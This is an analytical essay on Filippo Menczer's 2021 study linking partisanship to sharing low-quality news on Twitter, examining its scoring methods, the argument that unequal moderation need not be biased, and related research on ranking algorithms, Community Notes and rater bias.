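# Filippo Menczer on partisan asymmetry in vulnerability to misinformation

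## What the 2021 study measured and found

Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University, studies how information and misinformation spread through social networks. He directs the Observatory on Social Media, which the university founded with $6 million, half of it from the Knight Foundation, to investigate how misinformation spreads online and help journalists and citizens spot attempts to manipulate public opinion.

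In February 2021 Menczer and two colleagues at the Observatory, Dimitar Nikolov and Alessandro Flammini, published *Right and left, partisanship predicts (asymmetric) vulnerability to misinformation*, a short study of news sharing on Twitter. They asked whether people who share more partisan news also share more misinformation, and whether this differs between left and right. They found that strong partisans on both sides shared more links to unreliable websites than moderates did, and that the pattern was stronger on the right. They also used these findings to offer platforms some advice, which Menczer has since developed into a wider argument about moderation.

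The finding about the right had a precedent. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched Twitter accounts to American voter records and followed 16,442 of them from August to early December 2016. Among people who shared any political content, fewer than 5% on the left or in the centre shared anything from a fake news source, compared with 11% on the right and 21% on the extreme right. The 2021 study's new claim was that misinformation also rises with partisanship on the left, where the 2019 figures show little difference from the centre.

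### Why researchers rate websites

Both studies rate publishers rather than individual articles, partly for practical reasons. Checking each story takes time, and the 2021 study covers about 1.4 million tweets; once someone has rated a website, a program can classify every link to it. Researchers also defend the approach on principle. *The spread of low-credibility content* (2017), an earlier paper from Menczer's laboratory, tracks everything that a set of disreputable sources publishes, on the ground that these sources have both the intent to deceive and the processes for doing so. Grinberg and colleagues likewise define a fake news outlet by its lack of the editorial procedures that keep ordinary news accurate.

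In the 2021 study, misinformation means any link to a low-quality source, which is a website that human judges have put on a list of unreliable publishers. The list used was compiled by Melissa Zimdars and others, with labels ranging from "fake news" to "extreme bias". This method misclassifies some links, because an accurate article on a listed website counts as misinformation and a false one in a respectable newspaper does not.

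### From a month of tweets to 15,056 accounts

Nikolov and colleagues began with every tweet containing a link in a 10% random sample of public posts from 1 to 30 June 2017. That month, James Comey testified before the Senate and the United States announced that it would leave the Paris climate agreement. The sample may not be fully random, because Twitter has acknowledged that its 10% stream is not randomly distributed, according to *Political polarization of news media and influencers on Twitter*.

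The researchers kept accounts that had shared at least ten links to news sources of known political leaning and at least one link to a low-quality source. They then ran BotometerLite, a program that estimates whether software is operating an account, and removed a little under 1% as likely bots. That left 15,056 accounts with a total of 1,398,552 tweets.

These accounts were much more active than ordinary Twitter users. The sample averages 93 tweets with links per account. If it included about one tweet in ten, the average account posted about 930 such tweets in the month, or 31 a day, though a minority of very busy accounts will have raised that average. The median voter in the 2016 panel tweeted 0.1 times a day.

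Menczer later studied the effects of this kind of sampling in *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S. voter behavior characterizations* (Yang, Hui and Menczer, 2022), which took tweets about the 2018 midterm elections and selected accounts in different ways. When it selected accounts in proportion to how much they tweeted, over 65% had more than a hundred political tweets, compared with 12% or fewer in the other groups. The hyperactive accounts were also more prone than likely voters to share low-credibility information. A ten-link minimum inside a 10% sample favours the same sort of account, so the amounts of misinformation in the 2021 study can't be generalized to the typical user on either side.

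### The two scores

Each remaining account has a partisanship score and a misinformation score. The partisanship score P of a user u is the average leaning of the news sources the user linked to:

P(u) = Σ p(s|u) × v(s), summed over all news sources s

Here p(s|u) is the fraction of the user's links that go to source s, and v(s) is that source's political leaning, from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The leanings come from a Facebook dataset of 500 news organisations, with scores based on the politics of the people who liked each organisation's page. So v(s) describes a source's audience and only indirectly its content.

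The misinformation score M(u) is the fraction of all the user's links, to news or anything else, that lead to low-quality sources.

Take an invented user, Dana, with 50 links in the sample. Twenty go to news sources on the Facebook list: ten to an outlet at +0.8, six to one at +0.5 and four to one at −0.2. Taking the fractions over those twenty links, Dana's partisanship score is

(10 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.2) / 20 = 10.2 / 20 = 0.51

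which is well to the right. Five of the 50 links go to low-quality sources, so Dana's misinformation score is 5/50, or 0.10. A left-wing counterpart with the mirror image of Dana's reading would have a partisanship score of −0.51. To measure how partisan a user is, regardless of side, the study drops the minus sign.

An average score can mislead, because someone who links ten times to an outlet at +0.8 and ten times to one at −0.8 scores zero and looks like a perfect moderate. Scoring people this way also assumes that they approve of what they link to, which Nikolov and colleagues acknowledge is not always true. They looked at the profiles of 441 of their accounts and found that the most common hashtags matched the side where the score had placed those accounts.

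Most users shared plenty besides misinformation. The great majority on both sides had misinformation scores below 0.5, and low-quality links made up at most 9% of all links in the dataset. ("At most", because the published tally counts a link once for every label its website carries.)

Since M is a fraction, an account with 20 links counts as much in the results as one with 2,000. The study therefore describes how users differ from one another, not where most misinformation comes from. Most of it comes from very few people. In the 2016 panel, 0.1% of members accounted for about 80% of shares from fake news sources. For the 2020 election, *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* traces 80% of the fake news shared by a panel of 664,391 voters to 2,107 of them. Registered Republicans were over-represented among those 2,107.

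### Partisanship against echo chambers

Vulnerability to misinformation might depend more on the company people keep online than on their own politics. An echo chamber is a group of accounts that are densely connected to one another or share much the same content. The 2017 data contained two large ones, a dense conservative cluster and a dense liberal one, which appeared both in the network of who followed whom and in the network of who retweeted or quoted whom. Nikolov and colleagues used two measures of how deeply each user was embedded in such a group.

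Similarity compares the websites a user links to with those linked to by the user's friends, meaning the accounts the user follows. Links to the same obscure site count for more than links to the same popular one. In the preprint, Nikolov, Flammini and Menczer (2020) define the measure as the average over all of a user's friends, on a scale from 0 to 1. Clustering depends only on the follower network, and is high when the accounts connected to a user are also connected to each other.

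The correlation between partisanship and misinformation was 0.64 among left-leaning users and 0.69 among right-leaning ones, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Similarity and clustering also correlated with misinformation, at 0.33 and 0.30, but because they correlated with partisanship too, the raw correlations cannot show how much each variable matters on its own. The study therefore uses linear regression, which estimates how much the misinformation score changes with one variable while the other two stay fixed. Nikolov and colleagues first converted every variable into standard deviations to make the coefficients comparable. The number in brackets in the table is how much the variable adds to the share of variation that the regression explains (adjusted R²).

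| | Left-leaning users | Right-leaning users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisanship | 0.435 (0.3) | 0.651 (0.4) | 0.492 (0.214) |
| Similarity | 0.047 (0.003) | 0.023 (0.001) | 0.280 (0.068) |
| Clustering | 0.047 (0) | −0.095 (0.002) | 0.101 (0.002) |
| Explained by all three together | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.37 |

Within each side, the echo-chamber measures add almost nothing, and on the right, clustering has a small negative coefficient. On the left, partisanship's correlation of 0.64, when squared, shows that partisanship alone accounts for 41% of the variation. Adding both echo-chamber measures raises this to 42%.

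The regression in the last column includes all users and uses only their distance from the political centre. Its coefficient of 0.492 is the paper's evidence that partisans share more misinformation than moderates whichever way they lean. This figure is not enough on its own, because a strong pattern among right-leaning users could make it positive even if there were no pattern on the left. The separate regression for left-leaning users rules out that explanation.

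Similarity matters much more in this pooled regression, and the paper does not discuss why. This may be because the regression has no variable for which side a user is on. If right-leaning users resemble their friends more and share more low-quality links, the estimated effect of similarity will include part of the difference between the sides.

### What "asymmetric" means

The asymmetry is in the slopes, since the correlations of 0.64 and 0.69 are similar. A slope measures how steeply misinformation scores rise with partisanship, while a correlation measures how closely users fit the line relative to how much they vary. Suppose that scores rise from 5% among near-moderates to 15% among strong partisans on the left, and from 5% to 20% on the right. The two correlations will be identical if the scatter around the steeper line is proportionally wider, but the same step in partisanship goes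 with a 50% larger increase in misinformation on the right. The slopes in the study differ by roughly the same ratio (0.651 / 0.435 ≈ 1.5).

This reading depends on whether Nikolov and colleagues standardised their variables within each side or over both sides together, and they do not report which. If they did it within each side, the coefficients would be close to the correlations, and comparing them would reveal little about steepness.

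The variables were probably standardised over both sides together, which makes the two sides' coefficients comparable as slopes. This is an inference from the published figures and is not confirmed in the paper. If variables are standardised on the same users that go into a regression, the share of variation explained equals the sum of each coefficient times that variable's correlation with the outcome. For the left, partisanship contributes 0.435 × 0.64, or 0.28, and the other two variables add about 0.03 (using their correlations for all users). The total of 0.31 is well below the 0.42 reported in the table.

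A gap in levels is a difference between the average misinformation scores of left and right, and it can exist without a gap in slopes. If both sides followed the same line but the right had more strong partisans, the right's average would be higher even though the slopes were equal. The main result that Nikolov and colleagues report concerns slopes. They also say that right-leaning users were slightly more likely to be partisan and to share misinformation, but they don't give averages for each side.

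### What the one-link requirement does

To be included, an account had to have shared at least one low-quality link. Even in a 10% sample of one month's posts, 95% of active right-leaning users met this requirement, compared with 70% of active left-leaning users.

Every account that the rule removed had a misinformation score of exactly zero. Leaving them out flatters neither side, but in proportion it raises the left's average far more than the right's. Say, for illustration, that the average score in the final sample was 12% on the right and 10% on the left, a gap of 2 points. With the zeros back in, the averages become:

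- right: 0.95 × 12% = 11.4%
- left: 0.70 × 10% = 7%

The gap is now 4.4 points, more than double its earlier size. The 12 and the 10 are invented, but the sample understates the gap in levels whenever the right's average in it is at least as high as the left's and less than six times as high. A sixfold difference is unlikely, since Nikolov and colleagues call right-leaning users only slightly more likely to share misinformation. This part of the study's design therefore understates conservative misinformation rather than inflating it.

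The effect on the slopes is harder to work out because the paper does not report how partisan the missing left-leaning accounts were. If they were mostly moderates, adding their zeros would lower the moderate end of the left's line, making it steeper and closer to the right's. If they were mostly strong partisans, adding them would flatten the line and increase the asymmetry.

### Sharing is not exposure or belief

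All these results concern sharing. The study did not measure exposure (what appears in a person's feed) or belief. It defines the "vulnerability" of its title as the fraction of shared links that go to low-quality sources, which is narrower than the word suggests.

Differences in exposure could explain much of a partisan gap in sharing misinformation. Grinberg and colleagues measured exposure and sharing separately, estimating each voter's feed from the tweets of the accounts the voter followed. They found that 16.3% of people on the right got at least 5% of their political links from fake news sources, compared with 2.5% of people on the left. But when liberals and conservatives were exposed to a source that suited their politics, they did not differ significantly in how often they shared it. On this evidence, conservatives may share more misinformation largely because more of it reaches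 them, though people do choose whom to follow.

*Partisan Asymmetries in Exposure to Misinformation* (2022) examines the same problem in Twitter discussions of Covid-19. It reports a strong correlation between what users' friends posted and what they posted themselves. Conservatives again shared more misinformation than liberals, and hardline partisans on both sides were the most likely to amplify it.

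A count of shared links is an even less direct measure of belief, because it includes links that people share to mock them, to please their friends, or without having opened them.

The study covers a single month, so it does not show that partisanship makes people share misinformation, even though Nikolov and colleagues describe vulnerability in one heading as "most strongly influenced by partisanship". Partisans may seek out low-quality sites, those sites may make their readers more partisan, or something else may cause both. Nikolov and colleagues raise the question of causal direction and leave it for later work.

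Some of the correlation may also come from how the scores are calculated, since both are based on the same links. If a strongly partisan website is on both the Facebook list of news organisations and the list of low-quality sources, each link to it raises both scores. The paper does not report how far the two lists overlap.

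## Menczer's argument that unequal moderation need not be biased

The argument about moderation is missing from the earliest version of the study. Nikolov, Flammini and Menczer (2020) posted that version in October as a preprint called *Right and left, partisanship predicts vulnerability to misinformation*. The journal accepted the paper that December and published it in February 2021, with "(asymmetric)" added to the title.

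The results barely changed between the preprint and the published paper. The preprint includes 14 more accounts, and its partisanship coefficients for left and right each differ from the published ones by less than 0.02. In both abstracts, Nikolov and colleagues described the trend among left-leaning users as "similar, though weaker". The discussion of implications changed much more. In the preprint, they contrasted earlier research on conservatives with their own finding that "liberal partisans are also vulnerable" and wrote nothing about political balance in moderation.

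In the published version, Nikolov and colleagues wrote that "this is not a symmetric relationship". They noted that platforms had begun to moderate election disinformation more aggressively and faced accusations of political censorship for it. They concluded that attempts to be politically "balanced" rest on a "false equivalence" and are therefore biased, "at least at the current time", and suggested that government could help set guidelines for non-partisan moderation. They also added a caveat that the list of low-quality sources, on which the new conclusion depends, may reflect the bias of the people who judged them.

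### From unequal sharing to unequal sanctions

Put together from the paper and Menczer's later statements, the argument runs as follows:

1. Conservatives share more low-quality content than liberals do.
2. A platform that applies one rule against such content to everybody will therefore sanction conservatives more.
3. So unequal sanctions do not prove that the platform is biased.
4. A platform that forced the sanctions to come out equal would be favouring one side.

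An example shows why the logic is attractive. Suppose that 100 conservatives and 40 liberals on a platform break a rule, and the platform catches half of each group, so it sanctions 50 conservatives and 20 liberals. To sanction 35 of each, it would have to catch 35% of the conservative rule-breakers and 87.5% of the liberal ones. Liberals could then fairly complain that they were more likely to be sanctioned for breaking the same rule, even though the totals were equal.

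But the same totals of 50 and 20 could come from a platform where 100 people on each side break the rule and the moderators catch half of the conservatives and a fifth of the liberals. Nobody can tell the two platforms apart by the totals alone. The argument therefore shows that unequal totals don't prove bias, but it leaves open whether any actual platform was neutral. To settle that, researchers would need to know what fraction of each side's rule-breakers were sanctioned, and the 2021 study has no data on sanctions.

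The claim that conservatives share more misinformation is well supported, though the published paper argues for it in an odd way. Nikolov and colleagues infer that the two sides are not equivalent because partisanship is more strongly associated with misinformation on the right. That association describes how steeply misinformation sharing rises with partisanship, but the number of sanctions depends on how much offending content each side posts. The 2016 voter panel is better evidence for the claim, as is the finding in the 2017 data that a larger share of active users on the right than on the left had posted at least one low-quality link.

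The larger gap is between sharing low-quality content and breaking a rule. Most platforms don't prohibit linking to a listed website in itself, and their rules tend to concern particular claims or kinds of behaviour. A platform can also apply its rules evenly and still be partisan, if it polices only the subjects on which one side is more often wrong. The suggestion about government guidelines has a related problem, because the paper doesn't say whether "non-partisan" means the same rule for everyone or the same outcome for both sides. Only the first meaning fits the argument.

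The conclusion about forced equality also assumes that the source ratings are fair. If the raters marked down right-wing websites more readily than comparable left-wing ones, some of the measured gap would come from their bias, and a platform using similar lists would pass that bias on even while treating every user alike. Researchers who studied suspensions reply in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Social media users actions rather than biased policies could drive differences* that the gap persists when politically balanced groups of laypeople rate the websites.

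### The drifter experiment

Menczer's laboratory also tried to separate what a platform does from what its users do. For *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (2021), Chen, Pacheco and colleagues ran 15 Twitter bots from 10 July to 1 December 2019. They called the bots "drifters" because they had no political preferences and could not interpret content. Each drifter performed 20 to 30 actions a day, randomly selecting an action (post, like, retweet, reply, follow or unfollow) and then a target from sources such as its own feed or the trending topics.

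The only planned difference was the first account that a drifter followed. There were three drifters in each of five groups:

- Left: *The Nation*
- Centre-Left: *The Washington Post*
- Centre: *USA Today*
- Centre-Right: *The Wall Street Journal*
- Right: *Breitbart News*

Each drifter then added ten more accounts at random, five that its first account followed and five that followed it.

After that the groups diverged. Almost 15% of the links in the Right group's feeds came from low-credibility sources, a significantly higher share than in any other group. Chen and colleagues left Breitbart itself out of this count, so the starting point did not directly inflate the figure. The Right drifters also gained followers faster than the Left ones and ended up in denser networks. They stayed on the right, while the Left drifters moved toward the political centre and began to share some conservative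 content.

Since the bots had no beliefs, Chen and colleagues argue that conservative users' character need not be to blame for their exposure to misinformation. This fits the 2016 evidence that exposure explains much of the gap in sharing. It also complicates Menczer's argument, because a person with no particular appetite for falsehood who happened to start at Breitbart could end up sharing more of it, and would then face more penalties under a perfectly even rule.

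To look for bias by Twitter itself, the researchers compared the average political leaning of 50 recent tweets in a drifter's feed with that of tweets by the accounts it followed. If Twitter was holding back conservative posts, the feed should lean further left than those accounts did. Most differences were small. But judged by hashtags, the Right group's feeds were closer to the centre than the accounts the drifters followed, by 0.56 standard deviations, and judged by links, the Centre group's feeds were further left, by 0.76. Each of these differences was small at most on the other measure, and Chen and colleagues concluded that there was no strong or consistent evidence of bias. Still, both were in the direction that conservatives complain about, so the result is weaker evidence against bias than finding no difference would have been.

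The test was also narrow. Twitter's interface for researchers did not give access to the recommendation algorithm, so the feeds that Chen and colleagues collected may have differed from what an ordinary user saw. They acknowledge that they could not evaluate personalised ranking, friend recommendations, account suspensions or advertisements. Each group also had only three bots, and one Centre-Right drifter swung to the left after it happened to follow CNN. Because all three bots in a group started from the same account, the study cannot separate the effect of being on the right from the effect of starting at Breitbart.

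Menczer's research centre, CNetS, went further than the evidence allows when it announced that the bias on Twitter is conservative and comes from "user interactions (and abuse) rather than platform algorithms". The researchers could not observe the ranking algorithm, so their experiment can't rule it out as a source of bias. Menczer was more careful in Indiana University's account of the study, saying that the team had found "no evidence of intentional interference by the platform".

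### What Menczer told the FTC inquiry's critics

On 20 February 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into whether technology platforms restrict users because of their speech or affiliations. For *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (2025), Jackson asked researchers whether platforms moderate one side more and, if so, whether bias is the reason. Menczer answered that conservative politicians had alleged censorship for years, but that "a simpler explanation is that conservatives posted more low-quality content". He said that both the study using the 2017 data and the drifter experiment had reached this conclusion.

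He then conceded that research this old cannot show whether some platforms censor political content now, and mentioned reports that X, Twitter's name under Elon Musk, had suspended several liberal journalists. He should have conceded more, because neither study recorded removals or suspensions, so neither could rule out censorship in 2017 or 2019. They do offer a plausible alternative explanation.

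Other researchers have also offered explanations for unequal moderation. Daniel Kreiss of the University of North Carolina told Jackson that if companies moderate the right more, it is because they think the content is bad for business. David Broniatowski of George Washington University reported that Facebook's misinformation policies led it to remove vaccine-sceptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine ones. Because vaccine-sceptical content leaned right, this probably affected conservatives more, and Broniatowski attributed the disparity to "flawed enforcement, rather than political bias". However, his research starts from the platforms' published policies and does not assess whether the companies departed from them for political reasons.

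In a reply, researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics agreed that unequal moderation could reflect unequal sharing of misinformation. They added that this argument may not persuade conservatives who distrust the people who decide what counts as misinformation.

### Who gains from engagement and ranking

Moderation includes demotion, so a platform could also disfavour conservatives by showing their posts to fewer people. The evidence on this is much better, and little of it suggests that the right is disadvantaged.

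Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) made the widest comparison, in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*. They collected almost 11 million posts with news links, mostly from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. For each user, they compared the likes and reshares that the user's own links to different outlets received, so that a large following could not distort the result. They found no consistent advantage for the right. Both conservative and liberal news did better on platforms where most of the news shared their leaning.

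On every platform, a user's links to lower-quality sites drew more engagement than the same user's links to better ones, with a difference of about 7% between the lowest and highest quality. This held even on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so ranking algorithms cannot be the whole cause. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that users may prefer lower-quality content.

They also found that conservative users shared lower-quality news on each of the seven platforms, which extends Menczer's premise well beyond Twitter in 2017. Average quality was lower on the more conservative platforms, but this difference is harder to interpret because sites such as Truth Social attract people who reject stricter moderation, and the moderation rules may account for part of the gap. The study is observational, covers little more than one month, and leaves out Facebook.

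On Twitter, ranking seems to have favoured the right even before Musk bought the company. Andrew Guess of Princeton pointed Jackson to an experiment that kept roughly 1% of accounts on the old chronological feed after 2016. In most of the countries studied, personalised ranking boosted the centre-right more than the centre-left. An outside audit during the 2022 midterm elections, *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), corroborated the finding. The drifters could not observe Twitter's ranking.

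Later experiments on X had similar results. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed and liberal posts about 3% more likely, while posts from news outlets were 58% less likely. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views on the war in Ukraine and the investigations of Donald Trump, though their party loyalties did not change. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

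*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), by Morosini, Cen and colleagues, reports an audit of X in the weeks after the 2024 election, using 1,120 accounts run by AI agents with fixed political personas. Right-leaning posts were 23% more common in X's algorithmic "For You" feed than in the chronological one, while left-leaning posts showed no significant change. Even the left-leaning personas got 22% more right-leaning content, which is hard to explain by X showing people what they agree with. The "For You" feed also includes accounts that a user does not follow, so these figures reflect which posts X chooses as well as how it orders them.

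It would be inconsistent to treat these results as proof of bias while rejecting that inference for suspensions. Menczer's reasoning also applies when unequal treatment favors the right. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the algorithm made right-leaning accounts more visible in feeds from February 2023. The gain disappeared once the researchers controlled for verification, how agitating an account's posts were, and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted the account.

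That last control is awkward because Musk owned the platform. If the owner's attention makes accounts more visible and goes mostly to one side, controlling for it can hide favouritism. An explanation of unequal outcomes is neutral only if its variables are, and this applies equally to source ratings. In Germany, the explanation was also incomplete. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) reports that X's default feed showed more content from the far-right AfD than from any other party. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, who worked on the study, told Jackson that higher engagement accounts for part of this and that unknown factors related to party account for some of the rest.

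A formula with no reference to politics can also produce a lopsided result. X scores each post by adding up the predicted chances of different reactions, each multiplied by a weight. In the 2023 code the weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. Take two invented posts:

- 1% chance of a reply, 4% of a retweet, 20% of a like: 0.135 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.275
- 1.5% chance of a reply, 1% of a retweet, 12.5% of a like: 0.2025 + 0.01 + 0.0625 = 0.275

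The two posts rank equally, although the second should draw 50% more replies. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, found that low-credibility posts draw a smaller share of their engagement from replies. In their simulation, such posts got more exposure under this additive formula than they would if X required a minimum of predicted replies and quotes. The formula would presumably benefit whichever side shares more low-credibility links.

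X released new code in January 2026 and in August published weights that cut the value of a reply to 5, as Li and Gao note, so the experiments from 2023 and 2024 tested an older version of the system. Reading the code also leaves questions open. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's 2025 release and found 13 points where the running system depends on models, label lists or settings that X left out. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

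## Whether the gap depends on how misinformation is measured

The 2021 study counts every link to a listed website as misinformation, and the people who drew up the list may have been harder on right-wing sites. If so, what the study implies about conservatives could be wrong even if its calculations are right. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) set out this objection in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* before arguing against it. Most research on the subject relies on fact-checkers, journalists and academics, and if those groups lean liberal, the partisan gap could reflect their leanings. Most studies also ignore posts without links, which make up most of social media, and rate websites instead of checking individual claims.

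A sceptic can also accept that conservatives share more misinformation but deny that they are more gullible. Susceptibility is a person's tendency to believe false claims. Comparing it between left and right requires that both face comparable claims, which may not happen outside the laboratory. Later research answers the complaint about raters fairly well, but the evidence on susceptibility is much less settled.

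### What the list counts

Melissa Zimdars began the list in 2016, and by the time the study appeared nobody was maintaining it. That matters little for data from June 2017, when the list was current. The meaning of its labels is a bigger problem. Nikolov and colleagues report how many tweets linked to sites with each label, and how many accounts posted them:

| Label | What it covers | Tweets | Accounts |
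|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme bias | One-sided sites that may rely on propaganda or pass off opinion as fact | 55,064 | 9,833 |
| Conspiracy | Well-known promoters of conspiracy theories | 24,964 | 4,801 |
| Hate speech | Sites that promote racism, misogyny, homophobia and the like | 20,101 | 4,127 |
| Unreliable | Sites that may be reliable but need checking | 12,546 | 5,244 |
| Clickbait | Sites with exaggerated or misleading headlines | 11,589 | 4,489 |
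| Fake news | Sites that invent stories or grossly distort real ones | 8,027 | 3,133 |
| Rumour mill | Sites that trade in gossip and unverified claims | 3,885 | 1,364 |
| State propaganda | Government-sanctioned outlets in repressive states | 1,423 | 698 |
| Junk science | Promoters of pseudoscience | 427 | 237 |

The tweet counts for all the labels add up to 138,026, but most of the listed sites carry several labels, so the true total is lower. It must be at least 55,064, the count for the largest label. Sites labelled "fake news" therefore account for between 6% and 15% of the low-quality total. Only about one account in five linked to a site with that label, although every account in the study has a misinformation score above zero.

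A site can be labeled "extreme bias" largely for being one-sided, and "hate speech" describes hostility, not inaccuracy. The misinformation score therefore partly measures slant. The partisanship score also measures slant, through the politics of each source's audience, so some correlation between the two scores is built in.

Counting a label for slant as misinformation weakens the claim that partisanship predicts misinformation more than it weakens the claim of asymmetry. Slanted sites exist on the left too, so the label produces a gap between the sides only if right-wing sites are more extreme or if the judges applied it more readily to them. Nikolov and colleagues could have tested how much the label matters by recalculating the scores from the "fake news" and "conspiracy" labels alone, but they report no such test.

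Any overlap between the Facebook list and the Zimdars list, which the paper does not report, would make the problem worse. Suppose that a user has 100 links, of which 20 go to news organisations with an average leaning of +0.4 and none to a low-quality source. The user then adds ten links to an outlet at +0.9 that is on both lists:

- partisanship rises from 0.40 to (20 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.9) / 30 = 0.57
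- misinformation rises from 0 to 10/110 = 9%

If the outlet had been only on the low-quality list, partisanship would have stayed at 0.40. If more right-wing than left-wing outlets are on both lists, the overlap could also make the right's slope steeper. Nikolov and colleagues have put their data and code online, so other researchers can count the outlets on both lists.

### Whether other expert ratings agree

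If the Zimdars list were an outlier, other experts would rank websites differently. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, which together cover 11,520 sites and use different criteria, including factual accuracy, transparency and bias. The correlations between the sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, and Lin and colleagues conclude that experts broadly agree on which sites are better than others.

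This supports the 2021 study only indirectly, because the Zimdars list was not one of the six. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that their combined ratings would still contain any bias that all the raters share, and sceptics suspect such a bias.

Experts can also agree on a ranking but disagree about where low quality begins, which matters a great deal for a study that uses a list. On a scale from 0 to 1, the professional fact-checkers in the comparison gave Common Dreams, a progressive site, 0.03, Breitbart 0.18 and Fox News 0.48, so these fact-checkers, at least, were not lenient toward the left. The Iffy index, a list of unreliable sites, includes Breitbart and Fox News but leaves out Common Dreams. Someone who linked only to Common Dreams would therefore have a misinformation score of 0 under the Iffy index but 1 under almost any cut-off applied to the fact-checkers' ratings.

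### Politically balanced raters

Changing who does the rating answers the sceptic more directly. Mohsen Mosleh of the Oxford Internet Institute and four co-authors did this in a study of Twitter suspensions, *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They identified 100,000 users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020 and sampled 9,000, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. They examined what these users had shared in the month before the election, and checked nine months later which accounts Twitter had suspended. Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4.

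To rate the news these users shared, the researchers chose the 20 highest-volume websites in each of three categories: mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was, and so did politically balanced groups of laypeople. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group.

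Balancing the panel helps because opposite prejudices can cancel out. Suppose a left-wing and a right-wing site both deserve a rating of 0.5, and raters subtract 0.3 from any site on the other side. A panel that is half Democrats and half Republicans will give both sites 0.35. But if Democrats subtract 0.4 and Republicans only 0.2, the right-wing site gets 0.3 and the left-wing one 0.4, so balance fully removes the bias only when both sides are equally harsh. Still, the difference in harshness would have to be large to explain a fourfold gap. A more serious limitation is that the panels rated only 60 sites, which someone had already sorted into categories.

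The researchers found similar associations in seven more datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. Some of this evidence does not depend on rating websites. For instance, conservatives in several countries shared more unambiguously false claims about Covid-19, which is hard to explain by a dislike of slanted outlets. David Rand, a co-author, cautioned that the Twitter users they studied do not represent Americans in general, so the results may not hold for conservatives as a whole.

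### What Community Notes flags

In X's Community Notes program, users write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users vote on whether each note is helpful. A note counts as helpful only if people who usually disagree with one another approve of it. It doesn't depend on experts or website ratings. Since each note is about a particular post, with or without a link, the program avoids most of the sceptic's complaints about lists.

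Renault and colleagues analysed 218,382 English-language notes written between January 2023 and June 2024, and inferred each poster's politics mainly from the accounts they followed. About 60% of the proposed notes were on posts by Republicans. Users across the political divide were also more likely to endorse those notes, and 10.4% of them reached helpful status, compared with 6.8% of the notes on Democrats' posts. Among the 19,569 helpful notes, the ratio of Republican to Democratic posts was 2.3 to 1.

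That ratio is the product of two smaller ones. Users proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts (60.05 / 39.95), and those notes were 1.5 times as likely to succeed (10.41 / 6.78), which requires support from both sides. The success rate is the stronger evidence, because it should have been lower for notes on Republicans' posts if Democrats had been flooding them with petty or partisan notes.

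The number of proposed notes is easier to dispute. If few conservatives wrote notes, many misleading posts by Democrats would never get one, and voting on notes could not correct for that. The composition of X's users does not explain the gap, however. In a random sample of 474,394 posts, Renault and colleagues found that Democrats outnumbered Republicans even after Musk's takeover brought in more Republicans.

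The gap was widest on health, where Republicans wrote 82% of the posts with helpful notes, and narrowest on the economy, at 64%. It also varied with how the researchers inferred users' politics, and one of the methods they combined gave a smaller ratio of 1.7 to 1.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, argue that Community Notes' requirement for agreement lets polarising posts go without notes. A false post that one side defends may never get a note rated helpful, however many people propose one. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts and only 13 were rated helpful, which could mean that most of the notes were unfair or that Biden's supporters voted them down. The 2.3 to 1 ratio therefore describes only the misleading posts that both sides could agree on, and the ratio among all misleading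 posts could be higher or lower.

Even so, fact-checkers, balanced panels of laypeople and the users of Musk's own platform are unlikely to all err in the same direction. The choice of measure greatly affects the size of the gap but does not seem to change its direction.

### The supply of false claims

None of this shows that conservatives are more easily fooled. They could believe and share more false claims because more of the false claims in circulation fit their views.

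Kelly Garrett and Robert Bond tested this in a study described in Ohio State University's *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021). Every two weeks from January to June 2019, they picked ten true and ten false political stories with high engagement on social media. They asked 1,204 American adults to judge statements based on these stories, and a separate group to say which side each claim would help if it were true. By the separate group's ratings, 46% of the false claims helped conservatives and 23% helped liberals, while 10% of the true claims helped conservatives and 65% helped liberals.

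This mix could produce a gap in false beliefs by itself. Suppose that everybody, left or right, believes half of the false claims that help their own side and a fifth of all the others. The shares of false claims that each side believes are then:

- conservatives: 0.46 × 50% + 0.54 × 20% = 34%
- liberals: 0.23 × 50% + 0.77 × 20% = 27%

Conservatives could end up with a quarter more false beliefs even if they were exactly as credulous as liberals. In the real data, both sides did favour claims that helped them, and Garrett and Bond concluded that the mix of claims was the main reason conservatives did worse. They could not explain a slight difference that remained after they accounted for the mix. Conservatives were also more likely to call a claim true, whichever side it helped.

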